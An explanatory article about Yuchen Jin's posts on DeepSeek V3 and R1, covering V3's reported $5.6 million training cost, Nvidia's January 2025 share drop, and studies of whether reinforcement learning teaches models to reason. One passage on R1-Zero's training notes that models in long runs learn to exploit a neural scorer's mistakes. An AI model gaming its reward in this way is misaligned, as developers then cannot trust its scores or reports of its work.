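# Yuchen Jin on DeepSeek V3 and R1 and the market reaction of January 2025

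## Who is Yuchen Jin, and what did he post about DeepSeek?

Yuchen Jin is a computer scientist and a co-founder of Hyperbolic, a US company that rents out graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems) and sells access to openly released AI models. He was its chief technology officer when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, released two large language models (LLMs), V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. LLMs are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text themselves. The best-known ones at the time came from American companies, and DeepSeek's two models performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a much lower reported cost. A week after R1's release, Nvidia, the dominant designer of GPUs for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Fortune (2025) attributed the fall to investors' worry that the big technology companies would buy fewer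 of Nvidia's advanced chips.

Jin wrote about the two models on X, where he posts as Yuchenj_UW. He uses the same handle on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### From compilers to Hyperbolic

The fullest account of Jin's career is a profile that Hyperbolic (2024) published that May, eight months before R1. It is promotional, and its ranking of him among "a handful of engineers in the world" deserves little weight, but it is specific about his jobs and projects. Jin earned his first degree in computer science and engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China. He then moved to the University of Washington, presumably the "UW" of his handle, for a doctorate under Arvind Krishnamurthy, a specialist in networks and distributed systems. Jin came to specialize in machine learning systems, the software and networks that let many computers train or run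 a model together. At the AI Lab of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, he worked on an automatic scheduler for the learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model's internal numbers change at each step of training. Hyperbolic says the scheduler significantly sped up ByteDance's training. He also wrote infrastructure code for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

After that he joined OctoAI, a company that tuned AI models to run efficiently, and led a project there called Relax. Relax is a layer of Apache TVM, an open-source compiler that turns a machine learning model into instructions for a particular chip, so developers do not have to rewrite the model by hand for each manufacturer's hardware. Relax represents the whole model as a graph of operations, which lets the compiler rearrange and merge those operations before it produces code. Jin put together a team of six engineers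 for the project and led outside contributors from Amazon's cloud division, the chipmaker Qualcomm and several American universities.

Hyperbolic's founding idea came out of the same work. By the company's account, Jin read a blog post from OctoAI and the TVM community that described running two of Meta's smaller Llama 2 models on a consumer graphics card from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, for less money and with similar performance. He called it "a eureka moment". He reasoned that if any model could run well on consumer hardware, developers would no longer depend on scarce and expensive Nvidia chips. Hyperbolic therefore set out to build a decentralized network of machines. Customers of such a network cannot see whether a stranger's computer ran the model they ordered or a cheaper substitute. Jin said his co-founder Jasper Zhang, a mathematician, knew how to construct proofs that a machine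 on the network was running the right model.

By the time R1 came out, Hyperbolic rented out GPUs and sold access to ready-made open models. The second business makes it an inference provider, a company that runs finished models ("inference") on its own or rented GPUs and charges customers for the text processed. Hyperbolic advertises both services at a fraction of what traditional centralized providers charge.

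Jin's public position on openness was therefore well established before DeepSeek became famous. In the 2024 profile, he spoke of giving developers and researchers the tools to advance AI safely and openly, and the company said he had open-sourced nearly every research paper he had written. Openness also suited the business, because an inference provider without its own models can sell access only to models that others release. By October 2026, Jin was at Databricks, a US company that makes software for storing and analyzing business data and building AI systems with it.

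### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and is funded by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses mathematical models to trade, according to the newsletter writer Tony in *Inside DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, went into AI research with 10,000 Nvidia chips and a young team. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The model's files had gone online a day earlier with no documentation, which the programmer Simon Willison called a "mysterious release" in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. R1 followed on 20 January 2025.

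V3 has 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but only 37 billion of them, about one eighteenth, are active for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. The model uses a design called a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Processing a token therefore takes far less computation than the model's full size suggests. All 671 billion parameters must still be held in memory, which makes the model far too large for an ordinary computer.

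Training runs are usually measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor running for one hour. V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. It has the same computing power as the H100, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek Debates* that its links between chips are slower, which matters when thousands of chips work on one model. Multiplying the GPU-hours by a rental price gives the final-run cost, which for V3 is the widely quoted $5.6 million. That cost covers only the training of the released model and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of hardware.

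R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built to compete with OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and in these steps it can try an approach, check it and start again. The steps are called its chain of thought, or CoT. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, but DeepSeek showed R1's to users. In *On DeepSeek’s r1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he often found it more useful than the answer.

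Sebastian Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* lists the usual stages of training a language model as pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and alignment. Pre-training produces a base model, which can only predict how a text continues and has not yet learned to answer questions or follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate example answers. Alignment then usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well. In conventional alignment, the scores come from human preferences.

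For R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, DeepSeek skipped the middle stage, supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model. It automatically scored outputs for correct answers and for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. R1-Zero learned to reason at length, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on 800,000 samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. It also used those 800,000 samples for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

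AI News' *DeepSeek R1* (2025) counted eight models in the January release: R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models. All eight had open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters. Open weights do not imply open training data or code, and DeepSeek described the 14.8 trillion tokens behind V3 only as "high-quality and diverse". *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that V3's license, from December, ruled out military applications and several other uses. R1 came under the MIT license, a short standard license that allows almost anything, including resale and distillation. A firm like Hyperbolic could therefore run R1 and R1-Zero on its own servers and charge for them without asking DeepSeek. DeepSeek itself charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while o1 cost $60.

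### The traceable posts

Three of Jin's posts about DeepSeek from December 2024 to early February 2025 can be traced, and the text of two survives.

- 20 January 2025 or later, exact day unknown: Jin calls the "Aha moment" in the R1 paper "huge", because reinforcement learning alone had taught a model to reason. Gold, in *Pure RL Powers DeepSeek-R1s Insight*, keeps a copy in a collection of X bookmarks. No reach figure.
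- 22 January 2025, 03:14 UTC: Jin calls R1-Zero "the least censored LLM I've ever used" and announces that Hyperbolic is serving it along with R1. The user dubrado, in *Deep Seek R1 on Hyperbolic*, copied the post to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where it collected three points.
- 24 January 2025 or earlier: a post that Composio's *Notes on the new Deepseek r1* reproduced as an image, now lost. No text and no reach figure.

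The lost image was probably the "Aha moment" post, though this is unproven. Composio, a software company, placed the image right after a paragraph on the moments in training when R1-Zero detected its own mistakes, and introduced it with "As Yuchen Jin [...] puts it". If so, Jin wrote the "Aha moment" post within four days of R1's release.

Jin posted about R1-Zero at 03:14:01 UTC on 22 January 2025. On the American west coast it was still the evening of 21 January, the day after the release. The Hacker News copy is dated only "a year ago", but X builds each post's identification number from the time of posting, so the time can be calculated. Dividing the post's number, 1881903117270466609, by 2²² (4,194,304) gives 448,680,667,226, the number of milliseconds between 01:42:54.657 UTC on 4 November 2010 and the post. Jin wrote it before Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January, so he was not responding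 to the market.

No text of a post by Jin about V3's training cost or Nvidia's shares has been found. Hyperbolic's blog referred to R1's "(alleged)" low training cost in an article about a podcast, but those are the company's words, and the article is not signed by Jin.

### Reading posts at second hand

These posts survive mostly as quotations by other people, and the copies differ in quality. The one on Hacker News looks complete. It has an opening claim, a reason, and a closing promise that Hyperbolic will support open-source AI, Chinese or American, and it includes the original's URL. It leaves out the replies, where authors on X often add corrections or qualifications. The person who copied the post also gave it the headline "Deep Seek R1 on Hyperbolic", which presents it as a product announcement, although Jin's first line was about censorship.

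Gold's copy of the "Aha moment" post has a more serious defect, which is that it breaks off mid-sentence after "It turns out you just". Jin had just written that the result challenged a prior belief that reproducing o1 would take extensive chain-of-thought data, and he was evidently about to say what was enough instead. A critic would most want to test that missing claim. The R1 paper suggests some obvious endings, but any of them would be a guess at Jin's wording, and the strength of his claim depends on the wording. For example, "a good base model and the right reward" would be a far more cautious ending than one that mentioned only reinforcement learning.

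The same page has several paragraphs of "research notes" below the fragment. Jin did not write them, though a hurried reader could easily think he did. They contain mistakes that someone with his training would be unlikely to make, such as "context-to-text" as the expansion of CoT and a description of R1 as having "memory networks". Composio also made a mistake when it introduced him as the CTO of "Hyper Labs".

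One copy got three points on Hacker News, where prominent stories get hundreds, though that shows only how it did on one site. Views, likes and reposts on X would be the proper measure of reach, but the surviving copies don't include those counts. Composio's review reproduced one of his comments within days of the release, so at least one person outside Hyperbolic thought it worth repeating.

Jin's background is more relevant to some parts of the two posts than to others. He had spent years working on how to run models efficiently and cheaply, and he knew first-hand whether Hyperbolic offered R1 and R1-Zero and at what price. In the "Aha moment" post, he was interpreting another laboratory's paper, published a few days earlier at most. His comments on censorship reported his own experience with a model that his company had begun to sell.

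## Did V3 cost $5.6 million to train, and did that justify the fall in Nvidia's shares?

Jin's surviving posts do not discuss V3's cost or Nvidia's shares, though others argued over both. Hyperbolic complained on its blog of "sensationalized cost comparisons" and wrote that the real story was how scarce resources had driven innovation. Hyperbolic rents out GPUs, so it had a commercial interest in demand for them.

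### Where the figure comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides V3's training into three stages and prices each GPU-hour at $2, the assumed rental price of an H800.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

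Context extension trained the model to handle longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pre-training took about 96% of the GPU-hours. DeepSeek ran it on 2,048 H800s, which processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days, so all 14.8 trillion took just under eight weeks.

The rate of $2 an hour is reasonable. Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek v3*, thought it was "if anything high" and considered the total fair as long as it covered only computing. Even at $3, the total would be $8.4 million.

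A rough calculation can show whether 2.664 million GPU-hours were enough to pre-train V3. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to compute how to adjust the parameters.

- Work: 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations
- Time: 2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds
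- Required speed: about 343 trillion operations per second on each chip

The H800 has the same computing power as the H100, which Nvidia rates at roughly 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit. DeepSeek therefore needed about a third of the 16-bit peak, or a sixth of the 8-bit peak, a rate an H800 can sustain.

The calculation shows that the reported hours were enough for the reported work, but DeepSeek could have misreported the work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens, though he took the $5.6 million figure at face value.

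Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the most useful comparison, because Meta also published its GPU-hours. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which Willison calculated as 11 times V3's total. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. By the same formula, Meta's chips averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, almost the same as DeepSeek's. On this estimate, nearly all of the saving came from using fewer parameters per token rather than from getting more work out of each chip.

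### How DeepSeek lowered the cost

V3 uses few of its parameters for each token because it is a mixture of experts. A router scores the model's sub-networks, called experts, and picks eight to process the token, which also passes through a shared part of the model. Much of the benefit disappears if the router keeps choosing the same experts, because the chips that hold them fall behind while other chips wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on an adjustable bias for each expert instead. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how the model combines their outputs.

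The experts are on different machines, so tokens have to travel between them over the network. DeepSeek found that this would have taken about as much time as the computing. Its engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets each chip compute on one batch of data while it sends or receives another. They also limited each token to four machines to reduce traffic on the slower links between machines. Lyons (2025) notes in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* that communication still occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip. These measures explain how DeepSeek could match the speed of Meta's chips despite the H800's weaker connections.

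DeepSeek also did most of the heavy multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and the chip can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. But lower precision increases rounding error, and a single very large value can force the software to scale down everything around it until small values vanish. To limit these errors, DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the model. It also moved running sums into 32-bit storage at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

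Sources disagree about how new DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic in training was. Lyons describes the company as one of the first to do it, while Patel and colleagues say leading American laboratories had done so for some time. DeepSeek itself claims only that it was the first to validate the method on an extremely large model.

Compressed attention memory, the third of V3's well-known savings, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run and does little to explain the $5.6 million training figure. When a language model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. V3 stores a much shorter vector for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the memory per token as 70 kilobytes for V3, 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B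 and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that comes to about 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama. Using less memory per conversation lets one server handle more customers at once.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see what it contributes.) Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, still called it "deceptive" to price the model by the cost of renting GPUs for its final training run. He later added a note that his complaint was mostly about how the public had read the number, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusion.

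Lambert mainly argued that a laboratory needs many other runs before it can do the final one. It typically trains thousands of small models to find out which ideas work before it risks a large run. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a post-training method for Tülu 3. He guessed that V3's pre-training experiments took two to four times the computing in DeepSeek's table, which at $2 an hour would add $11 million to $22 million. The table also leaves out the cost of the early R1-type model that generated some of V3's fine-tuning examples.

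Estimates of what the whole company spends are far higher. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and estimated that DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million a year, though he admitted that he knew little about business costs in China. Patel and colleagues, writing for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for operating them. These are outside estimates, and the servers also handle customer requests and work for High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The $1.6 billion estimate does not conflict with the $5.6 million figure, which is what it would cost to rent the servers used for one training run.

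DeepSeek was also accused of secretly training V3 on 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred from China. Patel and colleagues actually estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, along with H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell to China. Amodei had said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, but he corrected this in his essay. He wrote that the H800s had probably reached China before the US banned them in October 2023, while any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek bought most of its training chips while the sales were legal. Smuggling matters for export policy, but it has little bearing on the cost of V3, because 2,048 H800s were enough for the reported run.

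Training R1 added little to the cost of V3. DeepSeek put the figure at $294,000 in a peer-reviewed paper in Nature in September 2025. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that the model trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 an hour for each GPU, that would cost only about $82,000, so the $294,000 presumably includes other work, such as training R1-Zero or generating examples. It excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 started from. TechSpot compared the $294,000 with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that his company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, but a fairer comparison would add V3's $5.6 million first, for a total of about $5.9 million. The disclosure supports Amodei's guess that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed. It fits less well with Patel and colleagues' suspicion that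 DeepSeek left R1's computing out of the first R1 paper because the amount would reveal a larger stock of GPUs.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Even the final-run cost looked startlingly low compared with the $100 million or more that American executives had mentioned. Lyons objected that neither Altman nor Amodei had explained what their totals covered. They could have meant one run, since 30,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each for 50 days cost $108 million, or included failed runs, data and salaries. He also said American laboratories have an incentive to quote large numbers, which help them raise money and scare off competitors, while a Chinese laboratory with few chips can attract engineers by quoting a small one.

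Amodei then made a better comparison, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that he considered stronger than V3 and that had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third to a quarter as much by the end of 2024. He allowed another factor of two because V3 was weaker. He therefore considered a saving of about eightfold "totally normal" and concluded that V3 was on trend at best. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with the figure he gave for Sonnet.

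The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020, Amodei's team published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which left out improvements in hardware and in how efficiently software uses it. He thought progress had sped up since. With the older rate and the same allowance for quality, the normal saving after a year would be about 3.4-fold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet had cost more than $19 million. Amodei also had reasons to play V3 down, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips.

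V3 was clearly ahead of Llama 3.1. Meta had released Llama 3.1 only five months earlier, and a fourfold annual decline would produce a saving of less than twofold in that time, whereas V3's saving was elevenfold. But Llama's design was unusually expensive to train for its quality, and the closed laboratories did not publish their GPU-hours. V3 was a large advance on anything shown in public, though its lead over the best private methods was probably much smaller.

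### The selloff

V3's training cost had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell 16.9% on Monday 27 January 2025. The company lost $588.9 billion in market value, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures in an article reposted by the trading platform iTiger. It was the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. Fortune reported falls during the day of more than 19% at the chipmaker Broadcom and 15% at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025) recounts that energy companies lost more than $40 billion because investors had expected AI data centers to need enormous amounts of electricity. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% on Tuesday but were still about a tenth below Friday's close.

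The delay makes it hard to blame the cost figure alone. Fortune noted that public excitement about R1 spiked over the weekend before the fall, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. Another possible trigger was a long bearish post about Nvidia by Jeffrey Emanuel, which pointed to DeepSeek's use of fewer expensive chips. *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, a post on a chip-industry forum, quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine on online chatter that Emanuel's piece "was an important catalyst". Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* rejects the usual explanation altogether, noting that AI watchers had been discussing DeepSeek for more than a year.

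Investors had other worries. In July 2024, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia had forecast that the gap between spending on AI and revenue from it would reach $600 billion by the end of the year. Two weeks after the selloff, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that investors were also nervous about delays to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The bearish case was that Nvidia's value depended on its customers buying more and more of its best chips. If DeepSeek could nearly match American models with 2,048 restricted chips, those customers might already have ordered too many. Lyons dismissed a further claim, made by some people online, that DeepSeek had escaped Nvidia's software, CUDA, by writing parts of its code in a lower-level language called PTX. PTX is also Nvidia's, and CUDA programs compile into it.

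### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

The most common reply was the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the idea to AI after R1's release. RCR Wireless' *Bookmarks* quotes him telling investors that when the price of tokens falls, "people can consume more".

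However, the paradox holds only if demand is highly responsive to price, as the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains, so greater use of AI is not enough by itself to protect Nvidia's sales. Suppose that a new method cuts the computing needed for each answer to a tenth and that prices fall by the same proportion. Total computing then falls by half if people ask for five times as many answers, and doubles if they ask for 20 times as many. Nadella's remark therefore depended on how strongly demand would respond, and there was little evidence about that in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox "overhyped" but closer to the truth than the bearish story, and they reported that DeepSeek's models were already affecting the prices of H100s and H200s.

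Amodei expected AI companies to put any savings into training better models, because better models are worth so much to them. A laboratory that learned to do twice as much with $1 billion would still spend at least that much. This argument did not depend on how many answers people buy. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an interviewer that investors had misunderstood R1. Fortune reports him as saying that refining models after pre-training would still take a great deal of computing. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the research group Epoch AI also concluded that algorithmic progress would probably lead to more spending on computing. This reasoning is weak in assuming that better models will continue to earn back their cost. If they did not, companies would have reason to keep the savings.

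Demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, 62% more than a year earlier, and its market value passed $5 trillion that month. Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected DeepSeek's methods to shrink the chip market were wrong about what happened next. Selling in January 2025 could still have been reasonable, since a share price also has to reflect possible bad outcomes.

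The growth is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox itself. Nvidia's revenue had already more than doubled in each of the fiscal years that ended in January 2024 and January 2025, and its percentage growth slowed after DeepSeek's releases. Demand also grew because reasoning models use more computing per answer and the big technology companies were racing one another to build data centers. Those companies might have bought as many chips, or even more, if V3 had been ten times as expensive to train.

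## Did R1 show that reinforcement learning alone can teach a model to reason?

In the "Aha moment" post that Gold copied, Jin wrote that pure reinforcement learning lets an LLM "automatically learn to think and reflect", which challenged the belief that matching o1 would take extensive chain-of-thought data. That belief was reasonable at the time because o1's reasoning was hidden, so a competitor that relied on supervised fine-tuning would have needed a large supply of worked solutions from somewhere else. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without them, and the model scored 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, against 79.2% for o1. Researchers have since argued mainly over how much of that ability V3's base model already had.

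### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave the base model a short template that told it to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between its own pair of tags. The template gave no advice on how to reason. According to DeepSeek's R1 paper, training then repeated four steps 10,400 times:

1. The model writes 16 separate answers to each of 32 questions.
2. Software scores each answer for correctness and format. In mathematics it compares the result with a reference answer, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
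3. The software compares each score with the average for the same question.
4. Training adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and answers with below-average scores less likely.

DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The comparison in step 3 gives each answer a number called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all scores in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of those scores)

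Here rᵢ is the score of answer i. Suppose the model writes four answers to a question, and correctness and format are worth one point each.

| Answer | Correct? | Right format? | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 | +1.41 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean score is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the first answer's advantage is (2 − 1) ÷ 0.71, or 1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the fourth less likely. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. GRPO therefore depends on a model that gets hard questions right at least occasionally.

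PPO, an older method, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory. DeepSeek also limited how far a single update could move the model and penalized it for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

DeepSeek did not use another neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because in long training runs models learn to exploit such a scorer's mistakes. This limited the method to questions whose answers simple software can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it had no reliable way to grade them.

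### The "aha moment"

AIME is an invitational competition for American high-school students in which every answer is a number. During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%. V3's training data ran to July 2024, so some of those problems could have been in it, despite DeepSeek's filtering. DeepSeek therefore tested the finished R1 on AIME 2025, which took place after training, and R1 solved 75% of the problems.

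R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the scoring did not directly reward length. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the surge.

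The "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It started again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for its researchers too, saying it showed "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning".

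The passage is weaker evidence than the test scores. It shows that the model had begun restarting its work without being told to, but not that restarting helped, because the printed version breaks off before any answer and the second attempt starts with the same squaring as the first.

### What the post simplifies

Most people used R1, and its training was far from pure reinforcement learning. The R1 paper gives scores for each stage:

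| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| R1 after first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| R1 after second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

The additional stages together gained less than two points over R1-Zero in competition mathematics, which supports Jin. They made a much larger difference to programming and instruction following.

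The examples for the first fine-tuning came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, used V3 to rewrite more in the same style, and had people check the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but DeepSeek preferred "I" for R1 because users found it more engaging. The company cautions that R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect DeepSeek's design choices and are not a sign of human-like intelligence.

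In the same table, a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6%, where R1-Zero had started, to 59.0%, which suggests that imitation can work quickly. Chain-of-thought data was even more useful for smaller models. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to Qwen2.5-32B, the model reached 47.0%, but distillation from R1's samples took it to 72.6%. Jin was right that a laboratory could do without a large collection of written reasoning, but once R1 existed, using such a collection was the better way to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

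Calling the method "pure" reinforcement learning also leaves out pre-training. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their answers became longer and repetitive. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. V3's pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and the company acknowledges that the base model was trained on "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen the better solutions among those the model could already write.

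### Was the reflection already there?

The first well-known replication appeared within five days of R1's release. AI News' *TinyZero* (2025) reports that Jiayi Pan of Berkeley reproduced the R1-Zero effect for about $30 with a small Qwen model on two mathematical tasks. The effect appeared only in models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm worked about equally well, so the result did not depend on DeepSeek's choice of algorithm. The newsletter called the replication a proof of concept and "not a general result at all".

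Most early replications used Qwen models, which made their gains hard to interpret. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question. With four worked examples in the prompt, the usual way to test a base model, it averaged 23.8%, and with DeepSeek's R1 template it scored zero. They suspected that Alibaba had included questions paired with answers in the pre-training data, which would make these base models resemble fine-tuned ones. If a researcher starts such a model with an unsuitable template, reinforcement learning appears to teach it mathematics from nothing, but part of the gain comes from recovering ability that the template had suppressed.

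Liu and colleagues also ran V3's base model, the starting point for R1-Zero, on 500 questions from the MATH benchmark and looked for reflection in its answers with both a keyword search and a language model. Before any reinforcement learning, the base model already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

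This contradicts Jin's post if the post is read as saying that reinforcement learning created reflection. It is compatible with DeepSeek's word counts, because a habit can be rare in the base model and several times as common after training. The improvement in scores is harder to explain this way, because V3's base model could write "wait" but still got only 15.6% on AIME.

Liu and colleagues also disputed the idea that longer answers show deeper reasoning. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so the model can drift towards them. Removing the division stopped the steady lengthening of wrong answers and did not hurt performance. With that change, the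 team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight GPUs. Some of the lengthening in R1-Zero-style training may therefore come from the formula, although the bias cannot account for a fivefold rise in correct answers.

Counting words is a crude way to measure reasoning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of R1-Zero-style training on a range of open base models, instead used GPT-4o to look for four behaviors: going back to correct an error, checking intermediate results, dividing a problem into smaller goals, and working through all the cases.

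### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The most influential challenge came in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. A single attempt is a poor test of this, because a base model might solve a problem only once in 100 tries. They therefore measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

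Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while losing some of the rarer ones. Distillation, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

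A base model could also reach the right number by luck if it guesses often enough. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's chains of thought for the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, which it got right less than 5% of the time. At least one chain was valid for 24 of the 25 problems. Lucky guesses are unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and the base models caught up there too.

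Several studies from 2026 support much of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

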